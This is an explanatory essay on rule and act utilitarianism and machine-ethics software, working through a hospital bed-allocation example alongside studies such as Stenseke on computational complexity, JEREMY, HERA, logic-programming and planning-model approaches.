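Calculating is harder under strain. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) cites an experiment by Joshua Greene and colleagues in which an extra mental task slowed people's utilitarian judgments but not their other moral judgments. Fatigue still matters when software does the calculating, because a tired doctor may have to check its inputs at four in the morning.

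### When others rely on the answer

A rule can produce a better outcome than calculation even if nobody miscalculates. Suppose two neighbouring hospitals each have one free bed, and patients A and B could go to either. Each hospital correctly works out that B has more to gain and holds its bed for B. One bed stays empty and A goes without, so the patients gain 6.0 life-years in total instead of the 9.0 they would have gained if both had been treated. An agreed rule that the northern hospital takes whoever fell ill first and the southern one takes the other would have given both patients a bed.

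If each hospital tries to account for the other's choice, each prediction depends on the other. Traffic lights solve the same problem for drivers. Each driver sees a signal, and nobody gains by ignoring it as long as the others obey. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. According to Stenseke, a computer can efficiently find a correlated equilibrium for any number of players, but finding the best one is generally intractable. A rule can therefore be stable and popular yet worse than one nobody has tried. Stenseke uses the term "optimistic conservatism" for the habit of trusting such rules because they have lasted.

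Calculating less can lead to a better result. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Perfectly rational players who know they will play exactly 100 rounds will betray each other throughout. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can be stable if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds.

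### Hare's two levels and Hooker's code

R. M. Hare built a moral theory around the limits of human calculation. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he imagined two extreme characters. The archangel knows everything, has no biases and can survey the consequences of every option at once, so he needs no rules. The prole can't think critically at all and must rely on principles that are easy to learn and quick to use. Real people are a mixture of the two.

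On Hare's two-level view, people should follow good general rules day to day and calculate when the rules conflict, or when a case is so unusual that the rules may not suit it. They also need to calculate to choose the rules, preferably when they aren't rushed.

In Brad Hooker's version of rule utilitarianism, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one with the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation came to accept it. Hooker calls his view rule-consequentialism because he gives some extra weight to the worst off.

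Suppose the best rule for allocating hospital beds gives a bed to patient A when patient B would have gained more. Hare would say that the staff decided sensibly but the bed went to the wrong patient, while Hooker would say that giving it to A was right. Software built on either theory could make the same recommendation. The difference would appear only when somebody judged the result afterwards, or when a doctor knew in advance that following the rule would do less good than breaking it.

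David McNaughton objected in 1988 that people can't divide their minds as Hare's theory requires. Someone who regards honesty as merely a useful policy may feel little guilt about lying and so lie more often than the policy allows. Hare had answered such criticism by saying that he did his own moral thinking this way, which shows that it is possible but not that it is common.

A program can easily keep rule-following separate from calculation, because its builder decides when it switches from one to the other. The doctor using it may find this harder. If she knows that the software overrides the rule when the expected benefit is large enough, she may be tempted to overestimate the benefit for the patient she prefers.

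### Whether a good rule collapses into calculation

The best-known objection to rule utilitarianism, which David Lyons developed in 1965, is that it turns into act utilitarianism once the rules are good enough. For example, a rule might give a hospital bed to whoever is more likely to die without it. This does no good if the bed can't help that patient, so a better rule would add "unless the bed would make no difference". The improved rule still fails when the bed would help that patient a little but help another patient more, so it needs another exception. Whenever breaking a rule would do more good than following it, adding an exception for that case would do more good too. After enough exceptions, the rule becomes "give the bed to the patient who would gain more", which is the choice act utilitarianism already recommends.

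The usual reply, which Hooker also gives, is that this assumes people will apply every exception perfectly. Suppose that in 50 of every 1,000 cases an exception would correct a mistake that the hospital's rule makes. If staff applied it perfectly, the average would rise from 5.1 life-years to 5.25. But if they recognised only 40 of these cases, and also applied the exception in 95 cases where the rule had chosen the right patient, the average would fall to about 4.9. The 40 corrections would gain 120 life-years, and the 95 mistakes would lose 285. A code without the exception would therefore have better results, even though the exception would help if staff applied it perfectly.

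More complicated codes are also harder to teach, and their followers' behavior is harder to predict. This seems to be a good reply as long as people are applying the rules, but it is much weaker for software, which can store thousands of exceptions without losing any. If the program can apply the exception above without error, its builder should include it. The same reasoning applies to each further exception, so the builder may end up with something very close to a calculation.

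That would be a problem for Hooker, who needs rule utilitarianism to be a different criterion of rightness, but not for a hospital that only wants a good decision procedure.

### Rule worship

A rule that stays simple faces the opposite objection. J. J. C. Smart argued in the 1950s that someone who cares about well-being has no good reason to obey a rule when they know that breaking it would produce more well-being. He called such obedience rule worship. The traditional example is a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Someone who never lies, because honesty is generally beneficial, would have to tell him or at least refuse to mislead him.

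Few utilitarians have been that strict. John Stuart Mill thought it could be a duty to steal medicine, or even kidnap the only qualified doctor, to save a life. Hooker's code requires people to prevent disasters, and this rule outweighs others such as the rule against lying, so it permits lying to the murderer. But losing 3.0 life-years is probably not a disaster in Hooker's sense, so a doctor who follows his code may have to give the bed to A while knowing that B would gain more.

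Hooker can answer that his theory doesn't rest on a duty to maximise well-being. He defends it on the grounds that it fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do. This makes the view consistent, but it gives an act utilitarian little reason to accept it.

Smart's argument is less convincing as an objection to following rules in practice, because his agent *knows* that breaking the rule would be better, while doctors usually only think so. In the example above, staff thought they had found an exception in 135 cases and were right in 40 (about 30%). A doctor with that record should normally follow the rule even when she believes she has found an exception. Breaking it makes sense only if the gain from being right would be more than about 2.4 times the loss from being wrong.

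### Which moral problems are hard to compute

Stenseke uses complexity theory to examine whether faster computers could remove the need for rules. Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work grows as the input gets larger. A problem is usually called tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. If each extra item doubles the work, the problem soon becomes too large for any computer to solve.

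An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, not always easy to find. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder, and no program can solve every instance of an undecidable problem, however long it runs.

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of n single acts when the value of each is known | Work grows in proportion to n |
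| Choosing the best combination of n acts when the value of each combination is known | About 2ⁿ combinations, and far more if order matters |
| Working out exact probabilities in an unrestricted network of causes | NP-hard, and so is approximating them |
| Planning over a limited period with incomplete information | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with no end date | Undecidable |

The bed case is in the top row, so its arithmetic is trivial. The calculation gets harder when treatments can be combined. Four possible treatments give 15 combinations, or 64 if the order matters. Thirty give more than a billion, even ignoring order. Adding up the separate benefits is not enough if treatments interact, because two drugs that work well alone may be dangerous together.

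Another of Stenseke's examples is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where the children get up to mischief whenever nobody is watching them. Similarly, patients in a ward with too few nurses can get worse while they wait. Deciding whom to attend to in such cases is, in general, PSPACE-hard, and even finding a schedule guaranteed to be close to the best is intractable. A ward will therefore need some rule of thumb, however powerful its computers are.

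Stenseke's results mostly concern exact solutions in the worst case on ordinary computers. They also depend on P ≠ NP, the assumption that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. Nobody has proved this, but most computer scientists believe it. Many hard problems become manageable when the input is small or has a convenient structure. For instance, probabilities are easy to calculate if each event in a chain depends only on the one before.

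Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is reasonable if "perfect" means guaranteed to find the best act in every problem anyone could pose, but it doesn't show that software will perform badly in a particular hospital. In the bed case, errors are much more likely to come from the survival estimates than from a shortage of computing power.

### Why rules are not automatically cheap

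Several researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into machines, have assumed that rules are easier to compute than consequences. Stenseke cites some evidence for this from 2020 work by Lindner and colleagues on judging whether a plan of action is permissible. Under a theory that forbids certain kinds of act, the time this takes grows in proportion to the length of the problem, whereas under utilitarianism the task is PSPACE-complete.

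A rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" takes little computation only if the machine can recognise X and if Y is always the right response. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" may mean little more than avoiding collisions, but there may be no limit to the ways a robot in a classroom could cause harm.

A machine could store the correct response to every possible situation and look up any answer in a single step, but somebody would have to fill in the table. Even if each of the 28 variables in the liver score were a yes-or-no question, the table would have more than 268 million entries.

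Rules that refer to other people's interests also require more information. Under the Golden Rule, a machine could check each act against its owner's preferences fairly quickly. If it has to consider what everyone affected would want, comparing two acts that affect 8 billion people with five preferences each takes 80 billion checks. That is still tractable, but nobody has the data. Many of the formal logics designed for software that reasons about duties are intractable, at least one is undecidable, and a tractable one that Stenseke describes can express only fairly simple rules.

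A machine can also learn its rules from examples, which makes them quick to use but shifts the work to training. In each case the rule is quick to apply at the bedside because somebody has already done the work or, as with New York's ventilator cut-offs, because nobody did it.

### The ambulance in the park

Even with a well-tested rule, cases will come up that its writers didn't think of. A standard example from legal philosophy is a sign that says "no vehicles in the park". Read literally, it bars an ambulance coming for an injured walker but may allow a noisy drone, which arguably isn't a vehicle. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) point out that limits on AI systems can likewise block what they should allow or allow what they should block. People usually see that the ambulance should be let in, so the researchers used the rule against cutting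 in line to study how people recognise exceptions.

The researchers recruited 407 people online in 2020 and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined standing in a queue at a deli (12 scenarios), for a bathroom (7) or at airport security (6). In each scenario, someone wanted to cut in for a reason such as replacing a dropped spoon, being about to vomit or having a flight in 20 minutes. Participants said whether this was acceptable. They also rated how much better or worse off it would leave the person cutting in and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation did it.

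The share of people who accepted cutting in line varied by degrees across the scenarios. If they had been applying a simple rule, nearly everyone should have given the same answer to each scenario. A rule with one exception, such as allowing people to cut in if they don't want the main service, couldn't explain the results either. Acceptance was most closely related to the rating about everyone doing the same. The benefit to the person cutting in had no clear effect.

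This finding gives some support to rule utilitarians, since asking what would happen if everyone did the same is close to their own test. It gives less support to act utilitarians, who count the benefit to the person cutting in line as much as anyone else's. If cutting in saves one person 20 minutes and delays ten others by a minute each, an act utilitarian should approve, other things being equal. Participants seem to have looked mainly at the harm to the people waiting, so software that copied their judgments would not be giving act-utilitarian advice.

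Awad and colleagues also found that the order of the rating questions and the yes-or-no question made no significant difference in any scenario. They suggest that participants were already weighing the consequences when they judged. But each order had only about 50 people per queue, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

The researchers used the answers to build a model with three layers. The first describes the situation, including the place and the reason for cutting in, the second contains estimates of the effects, and the third gives the verdict. The place can affect the verdict directly, as in a quick judgment by rule, or the situation can affect it through the estimates, as in slower deliberation. The model adapts an existing method for representing conditional preferences, such as preferring red wine to white if there is meat.

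The model predicted participants' verdicts better than most of the standard machine-learning methods in the comparison. However, the researchers seem to have chosen its connections after analysing the full set of answers, which may have given it an advantage. They expect the approach to work for other rules, but queues are very different from intensive care. The model also can't establish whether people are right to accept what they do, since it only represents their judgments.

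### When to depart from the rule, and who decides

A hospital that mostly follows rules needs some way to notice the cases they don't fit. Several signs are worth programming into the software or teaching to staff:

- **The rule works against its own purpose.** The ban on vehicles exists to keep people in the park safe, and stopping the ambulance would do the opposite.
- **Two rules conflict.** One may give priority to the sickest patient while another says not to move anyone who is already in a bed.
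- **The case is unlike those used to test the rule.** New York's ventilator schedule, for example, suited patients with COVID-19 less well than earlier ones.
- **There is a new option.** Another hospital may have a bed for B.
- **The stakes are unusually lopsided.** Departing may be worthwhile even if it is probably a mistake, provided that the mistake would cost very little.

A calculation that favours the other patient is not enough by itself to justify breaking the rule. Noisy estimates will often conflict with a good rule, and a hospital that made an exception each time would in effect have no rule. The doctor should also ask whether she would want every doctor in the same position to make the same exception. If not, she may just be favouring a patient she likes.

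The software should point out a possible exception and explain it, but keep recommending the rule's choice until a person decides otherwise. When there is time, a second doctor who isn't treating either patient should have to agree to the exception. In the earlier example, the first doctor sees an exception in 40 cases where there is one and 95 where there isn't. If the second doctor is equally accurate and judges independently, they will agree on about 32 of the 40 and 9 or 10 of the 95. About 77% of departures from the rule are then correct, and the hospital's average rises to 5.17 life-years instead of falling to 4.9. Most of this benefit disappears if the second doctor just reads and signs the first one's note.

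If waiting for a second opinion is likely to do the patient more harm than good, one doctor should be able to act alone and explain afterwards, but neither doctor should be able to change the rule for future patients. Stenseke notes that legal rules look simple to follow partly because courts interpret them when they are unclear and hear appeals when they go wrong. In a hospital, a committee can do this work, adding an exception when the same kind of case keeps coming up and staff have shown they can recognise it.

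The committee needs a record of the cases where staff considered an exception but kept to the rule, as well as the cases where they departed from it. Even then, it will know little about how the patients who didn't get a bed would have done with one. When two patients are too close for the calculation to rank, the hospital could choose between them by lot. This would lose almost no expected life-years and would give the committee a fair comparison between patients who got a bed and similar patients who didn't.

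## Ways to write utilitarian reasoning into software

The hospital software described so far does little more than arithmetic. Someone enters survival chances and years of life, perhaps from a survival model like those behind the liver score, and the program multiplies, subtracts and ranks. Researchers in machine ethics have also written programs that work out some of the consequences themselves. The designs differ in what people must supply and how much they must redo when a fact changes.

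| Design | What people must supply | What happens when B's test result arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring form | Options, people affected, and a score and likelihood for each person under each option | Somebody fills in the form again |
| Causal model | Possible actions, current facts, a rule for how each consequence comes about, and values | Somebody changes one fact, and the program works out the new consequences |
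| Logic program | Much the same, plus rules for how events unfold over time, with the moral principle in a separate part | Somebody adds the event, and the program works out what follows |
| Planning model | Every situation that might arise, the chances of moving from one to another, and values | The program looks up the best action for the new situation, if the model includes it |

### Scores on a form

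*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program that follows Bentham's version of act utilitarianism, which equates well-being with pleasure. For each action, the user names the people it affects and estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each of them, from "very pleasurable" (2) to "very displeasurable" (−2). The user also says whether that result is very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and displays the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, it displays all of them as equally right.

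Here is the bed case after the test, with survival entered as very pleasurable and death as very displeasurable.

| | Entry for A | Entry for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed to A | Survives, very likely: 1.6 | Dies, very likely: −1.6 | 0 |
| Bed to B, one way of entering it | Survives, somewhat likely: 1.0 | Survives, not very likely: 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Bed to B, another way | Survives, somewhat likely: 1.0 | Dies, very likely: −1.6 | −0.6 |

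JEREMY recommends B under the first description of B's prospects and A under the second. Both descriptions are accurate, because a 0.3 chance of surviving is also a 0.7 chance of dying. The recommendation changes because the form accepts only one outcome per person under each action, while calculating expected utility requires all of them. The same problem arises with A, who has an even chance of surviving without the bed. That chance adds 1.0 if the user enters it as survival and subtracts 1.0 if the user enters it as death.

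A builder could change the form to accept both outcomes. Giving A the bed would still score 0 and giving it to B would score −1.2, so JEREMY would correctly favour A. But on Monday's figures both options would score 0, although B should get the bed, by 6.0 life-years to 3.0. The three likelihoods are too coarse to distinguish B's 0.6 from an even chance, and ten and twelve more years of life both count as "very pleasurable". A new fact therefore changes the advice only if the user thinks it is big enough to change a label.

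JEREMY's main advantage is that a doctor can check the whole calculation by hand. Anderson and colleagues also argue that an ideal version might follow act utilitarianism better than people do, because it could do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. They conclude that machines can do at least as well as people who have the same data. The bed case suggests that this is a smaller achievement than it sounds, because JEREMY's arithmetic was perfect and it favoured nobody, but the result still depended on how the user worded one entry. JEREMY also considers only the actions that the user enters, and if the user forgets somebody, the total is the same as if the action didn't affect that person.

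Anderson and colleagues moved on from act utilitarianism because they thought it could justify violating one person's rights for the benefit of others. Their next program, MedEthEx, weighs several duties instead.

### Causal models

*The HERA approach to morally competent robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents a software library for robots, which includes utilitarianism and several other ethical principles. HERA stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes how to use the library. A person first writes a model of what causes what, and the program then checks whether an ethical principle, expressed as a logical formula, permits an action in that model.

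Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give an example from Juno, their group's re-implementation of HERA. A smart home can turn on the lights and try to evacuate the people inside. Its model contains these rules:

- People can see if the lights are on or it is daytime.
- They leave the house if there is an evacuation attempt and they can see.
- They are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

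Having the lights on has a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a value of 10. Juno combines the two actions into four options. If fire is the only danger, adding up the values gives these totals:

| Option | Fire at night | Fire by day | No fire, by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Turn on the lights | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| Try to evacuate | 0 | 10 | 10 |
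| Do both | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The act-utilitarian rule forbids an option if another has better consequences overall. In a fire at night, the house should therefore turn on the lights and evacuate, while by day it should evacuate and leave the lights off. When night changes to day, the program derives new totals for the four options from that single changed fact, so nobody has to score them again. With JEREMY, a user would have to notice that daylight matters and work out how it affects each option.

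The last column shows a mistake in the model. When there is no fire, evacuating people scores as well as leaving them alone, because nobody gave evacuation a negative value. Counting a benefit twice would be worse. If somebody also gave "people leave the house" a value of 10, evacuating without a fire would score 20, and the system would evacuate the residents every day.

Dennis and Fisher found a different fault. Their model used the principle of double effect, which forbids, among other things, using a bad effect as a means to a good one. The lights counted as a bad effect, and people needed them to get out, so the model ruled out evacuating anyone from the house. Dennis and Fisher had written the model themselves and had not foreseen this. They argue that showing such a model to the people it will affect and asking for their approval isn't enough, since many of them would miss the problem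 too.

They now tend to treat the use of electricity as a separate, later result of the lights being on, and no longer as a means of escape. This change doesn't affect the utilitarian total, because −1 counts the same wherever it comes in the causal chain. That is an advantage of adding up values, but the total will still be wrong if somebody omits a cost or counts a benefit twice.

Software can also use a causal model to explain its judgments. Juno tests whether one thing caused another by reversing the first and checking whether the second still happens. In the night-time fire, people would not be safe if the lights were off, so having the lights on is a cause of their safety. A hospital could use the same method to show a doctor which facts a recommendation depends on.

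Uncertainty is more awkward, because the facts in the fire model are simply true or false. A model of the bed case might include the fact that B is a responder, which makes the bed worth 9.6 life-years to B instead of 0.6. On Tuesday, the probability of this is 0.2. The hospital could run the model once with B as a responder and once as a non-responder, and weight the results:

0.2 × 9.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 2.4

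This is less than A's 3.0, so A still gets the bed. But ten uncertain facts of this kind would require running up to 1,024 versions.

The bigger limitation is that a person has to build the model. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) points out that a HERA agent cannot revise its causal model when it encounters new information or a new environment. The agent can respond when a fact already in the model changes, such as whether it is daylight, but a programmer has to add any new kind of fact. Juno can combine the actions on its list but can't add "call the fire brigade" to it. The model also treats "people" as a single group, so a resident who cannot manage the stairs would count as safe once the others had left.

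### Logic programs

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, object that many programs contain moral answers their programmers have already worked out, and want the program to do more of the moral reasoning. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, continue this work and explain the objection with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever to divert it towards one. Some programs store "pulling the lever kills one person" as a direct effect of the action. Sarmiento and colleagues think the program should store only that the lever diverts the trolley, and derive the death from what happens next.

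The difference matters when the facts change. Suppose a hospital's program stores "giving A the bed kills B", and at nine o'clock another hospital offers to take B. The stored statement is now false, and it stays in the program until somebody finds and corrects it, along with any others like it. The program could instead store "giving A the bed leaves B without one" and "a patient in B's condition who has no bed by midnight dies". (Real prognoses are never this certain.) Then, when somebody adds the other hospital's offer, the program no longer concludes that B will die.

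Sarmiento and colleagues use answer set programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them all. Some rules describe which conditions each event starts or ends. The values and the moral principle are in separate parts of the program, so the programmer can change the principle without rewriting the facts.

The act-utilitarian rule is the same as in HERA. According to Sarmiento and colleagues, Berreby and colleagues also wrote a version of rule utilitarianism. It forbids an action if everyone following the rule behind it would produce less utility than everyone following the rule behind some other action. A hospital could run the act and rule versions on the same cases to see how often they disagree.

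These programs can explain a recommendation as a chain of events, such as "B has no bed, so B will be untreated at midnight". Sarmiento and colleagues believe most systems in the field are limited because they can't establish complicated causal links like this. Some programs compare the situation before and after an action and attribute every change to that action. If a gunman shoots the person on the side track before the trolley arrives, such a program would attribute the death to whoever was at the lever.

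This error is serious when the question is who was responsible, but it needn't affect a utilitarian choice. The gunman's victim dies whether or not anyone pulls the lever, so the death counts equally against both options. The program has to predict what would happen under each option, but it doesn't have to decide who caused it.

In a harder example from Sarmiento and colleagues, wastewater from two factories reaches the same lake. One factory makes loudspeakers and the other makes life-saving medicine, and the plant that treats the medicine factory's waste has broken down. Either factory alone could pollute the lake enough to leave a village without drinking water. If both start production at once, the test of reversing one event implies that neither caused the harm, because the village would have lost its water even if only one had started.

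Sarmiento and colleagues instead adapt the NESS test from legal theory. Under this test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Both factories are therefore causes. If the loudspeaker factory starts hours earlier, it alone is the cause, because the village has already lost its water by the time the medicine factory starts.

A utilitarian can conclude little from this. Suppose, for example, that losing the village's water has a value of −100, the loudspeakers 10 and the medicine 60.

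| | Medicine factory starts | Medicine factory stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker factory starts | −30 | −90 |
| Loudspeaker factory stays shut | −40 | 0 |

Separate programs run the two factories. If each program predicts that the other factory will start, it will start its own, because the total is −30 if both run and −90 or −40 if only one does. Both factories then start, although keeping both shut would have been better by 30. The same problem arose when two hospitals each held a bed for B. Identifying both factories as causes doesn't change the totals, so it wouldn't stop an act-utilitarian program from starting them. A single program that chose for both factories would keep them shut, and so would two programs that followed a suitable agreed rule. The NESS test is more useful afterwards, when the villagers want to know whom to hold responsible.

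The design is also limited because Sarmiento and colleagues assume that time moves in steps and that each action has a definite result, so their program doesn't weigh probabilities. In their example of a decision to make a vaccine compulsory, the moral question changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group. Logic programs of this kind usually treat a statement as false if they cannot derive it, so a program without information about the allergies would proceed as if there were none.

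### Planning models

Programmers usually model a robot's planning as a Markov decision process when outcomes are uncertain. The model lists the situations that might arise, the actions available in each, the probability that an action will lead from one situation to another, and a reward for being in each situation. A utilitarian builder would make the rewards represent well-being. The program then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a policy specifies an action for every situation.

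To compare actions, it works backwards from the end. If K is an action, m′ is a situation it might lead to and K′ is an action available there, the value of K is

Q(K) = Σ P(m′) × max Q(K′)

For each situation that might come next, the program multiplies its probability by the value of the best action in that situation, then adds up the results.

In the earlier example of three plans, moving B out after a bad test result was worth 1.7 life-years and leaving B in place 0.6. The formula takes the better of these, so the value of putting B in the bed at once is

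0.6 × 9.6 + 0.4 × 1.7 = 6.44

Holding the bed empty until the test is done is worth 6.26, which is less than giving it to B now, so B should get it. But if nobody has listed "move B" as a possible action, the best outcome after a bad result is worth 0.6. Starting with B is then worth only 6.0, and the program wrongly recommends leaving the bed empty today because it lacks an option for Wednesday.

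When the result arrives, the program doesn't need to calculate anything, because the policy already covers both results. But if researchers discover that responders are rarer than previously thought, someone has to correct the probabilities and rerun the whole calculation. If B develops a complication that the model doesn't include, the policy contains no action for it.

### Expected act utilitarianism as a logic

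*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) combines this kind of planning with deontic logic, the logic of obligation. In its expected act utilitarianism, an agent ought to bring something about if every action with the highest Q guarantees it. On Tuesday, only giving A the bed has the highest Q, so the hospital ought to ensure that A gets the bed. It has no obligation to ensure that A survives, because no action guarantees that. The logic can, however, express an obligation to give A at least a 0.8 chance of survival.

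When B's chance with the bed is exactly 0.35, the two patients tie. Act utilitarianism then implies that the hospital is obliged to give the bed to one of them, but not to either one in particular. The program that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote to check obligations doesn't reproduce this result. For simplicity, it settles ties by picking a single best policy, so it would report an obligation to give the bed to whichever patient the tie-break favoured. They say that anyone who needs the full definition could modify the program.

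In the first version of the logic, obligations depended only on what the next action guarantees. In one example, a first move can lead to an outcome worth 7, but a rival move is worth 7.5 and is therefore best. Raising the outcome from 7 to 10 makes the first move best, but that move alone doesn't guarantee the outcome, because the agent still has to choose correctly at the next step. The 2024 paper therefore adds "strategic" obligations, which depend on what the best policy guarantees if the agent follows it throughout.

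This assumption implicitly settles the case of Professor Procrastinate. The formula assumes that she will make the better choice after agreeing, so agreeing is worth 10 and declining is worth 6. She therefore ought to agree, which is the possibilist's answer. To get the actualist's answer, the builder has to treat her follow-through as an event with a probability instead of as a choice. How the builder models her follow-through determines whether she should agree, though many builders would take it for a technical detail.

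Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. Each time it tries to move to the next square on a grid, it has a 70% chance of going the intended way. It gets 10 points for being at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else. The best policy under this scoring takes a short route over a children's playground, because the points don't reflect the harm an accident would do to the children.

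A utilitarian would include the risk to the children in the rewards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prefer an explicit obligation to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%, because they think adjusting rewards becomes more arbitrary as the number of moral conflicts grows. With their most successful method, the drone approximately met this requirement, and its expected total reward fell from 142 to just under 120. Both approaches depend on someone knowing that the playground is there.

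The checking program can handle fairly large models. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested it on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 situations and more than 3 million possible transitions. Checking an obligation took between 20 and 25 seconds in most of the cases for which they report times. A hospital would find it much harder to get the probabilities than to do the calculation.

In this logic, "you ought to give A the bed" means only that giving A the bed has the highest value, so it is not very helpful as an explanation. The doctor also needs to see that B's chance has fallen to 0.3. The logic is more useful for checking whether a policy meets a requirement, such as a limit on how often patients wait more than an hour.

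The values assigned to outcomes need as much checking as the probabilities. Nallur describes a robot, built by Vanderelst and Winfield, that predicted the results of its plans every few seconds. It gave large negative values to results that broke Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, such as the law against harming humans. Nallur warns that a small typing error in such values could reverse the robot's priorities while the program still ran normally.

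### Looking for an acceptable action instead of the best

Some programs judge actions without calculating totals. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) proposes a system in which an agent has several values, such as freedom and security, and a minimum standard for each. An action is acceptable if it brings about a situation that fits those standards better. This is satisficing consequentialism, which requires only a good enough result.

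In the bed case, if the hospital accepts any gain of at least 2 life-years, both patients qualify on Tuesday, A with 3.0 and B with 2.4. Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between equally suitable actions for later work, so their system wouldn't determine which patient should get the bed. An act utilitarian would also object that the 0.6 life-year difference matters even if both results are acceptable. But a program that returns a short list leaves more of the decision to the doctor, which may be sensible when the estimates are poor.

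### Options and people that nobody entered

None of these designs can detect whether its list of actions or outcomes is complete. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that they model only a small sample of actions. Kolker and colleagues assume that someone has supplied the possible outcomes their program compares. They suggest that a planning algorithm could generate these outcomes in future. That would save a lot of work, but the algorithm would still build its plans from actions a person had described.

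Leaving people out of the calculation can also change the advice. On Monday, giving the bed to B would gain 6.0 life-years and giving it to A would gain 3.0, so B should get it. Suppose, though, that B would need the bed for two weeks and A for only three days. If the hospital could expect to gain another 4.0 life-years by using the bed for new patients during the other eleven days, choosing A would gain 7.0, and A should get it. A program that counts only A and B will still recommend B, and its calculation will look sound.

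The builder can at least make omissions easier to notice. The software could prompt the doctor to estimate how long each patient will need the bed and who else might use it. It could also let the doctor add an option, and it could record what staff did when they rejected every option on the screen. If they keep sending patients to another hospital, somebody should add transfers to the list. Missing people are harder to notice this way, because patients who would have arrived later aren't there to object when the decision is made.

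### How many of these systems exist, and how people have tested them

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 machines with some form of ethics in their programming. They classified nine as purely consequentialist and reported that nearly all consequentialist systems use act utilitarianism. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science. They found much more discussion of utilitarianism than of some other principles, but listed only seven frameworks that apply it, including JEREMY and the system by Berreby and colleagues. They added that anyone who applies utilitarianism has to define welfare first.

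More than half of the papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. About half of the rest used formal proofs, so only around a quarter of all the papers compared a system's output with expert judgment, public judgment or the law. The survey lists no evaluation for JEREMY or HERA, and only example scenarios for the system by Berreby and colleagues. There were no shared benchmarks. About three in four systems needed their input prepared by hand, and only about 35% explained their output.

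Nallur observes that many researchers count a system as successful if it resolves a moral dilemma in a particular way. This is a weak test of a utilitarian program. The trolley problem has two options and certain results, and its description includes everybody who might die. A program can therefore pass without being able to handle a person left out of the description, a vague probability or a third option. The grids and simulated cart in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's work have uncertain results, but their designers still specified every action in advance.

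By contrast, the UK's liver score has ranked real patients since 2018 by subtracting one prediction from another, which is some evidence that a hospital can do without elaborate logic. For a single choice between two patients, the expected-gain calculation is enough, and a small causal model could help to explain it. A planning model is worth the extra work if the hospital can run more tests or move patients later, because the best choice now then depends on what staff will be able to do later.

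## Adding limits and other moral views

Suppose that on Monday B is awake, understands that intensive care offers the best chance of survival, and refuses it. Treating B would still gain 6.0 life-years and treating A only 3.0. Unless the software accounts for refusals, it will recommend treating B against B's will.

Few hospitals would accept that advice, and builders rarely let total benefit alone decide. Some of their reasons concern rights and consent, as in this case, and others concern fairness, as when the liver score disadvantaged younger patients. Anderson and colleagues gave up act utilitarianism, citing a case in which it permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

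John Stuart Mill gave a utilitarian reply in the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, where he argued that justice is part of utility. He thought society ought to protect people's rights because everyone's security depends on it. If people knew that a hospital treated patients by force, some would stay away until it was too late. Doctors would also sometimes be wrong when they were sure that force would help. These harms fall on future patients, so a calculation about A and B omits them. A utilitarian can therefore support a ban on forced treatment to account for the omitted harms.

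Critics think this gives the wrong reason for the ban, because B could still complain even if the hospital kept the forced treatment secret and frightened nobody. A builder can put the ban into the software without settling that dispute, but has to decide whether a large enough benefit should ever override it.

### Ruling options out

A hard constraint removes an option before the software compares totals. If the constraint excludes forced treatment, A gets the bed, and the software can show that this results in 3.0 fewer life-years than the excluded option.

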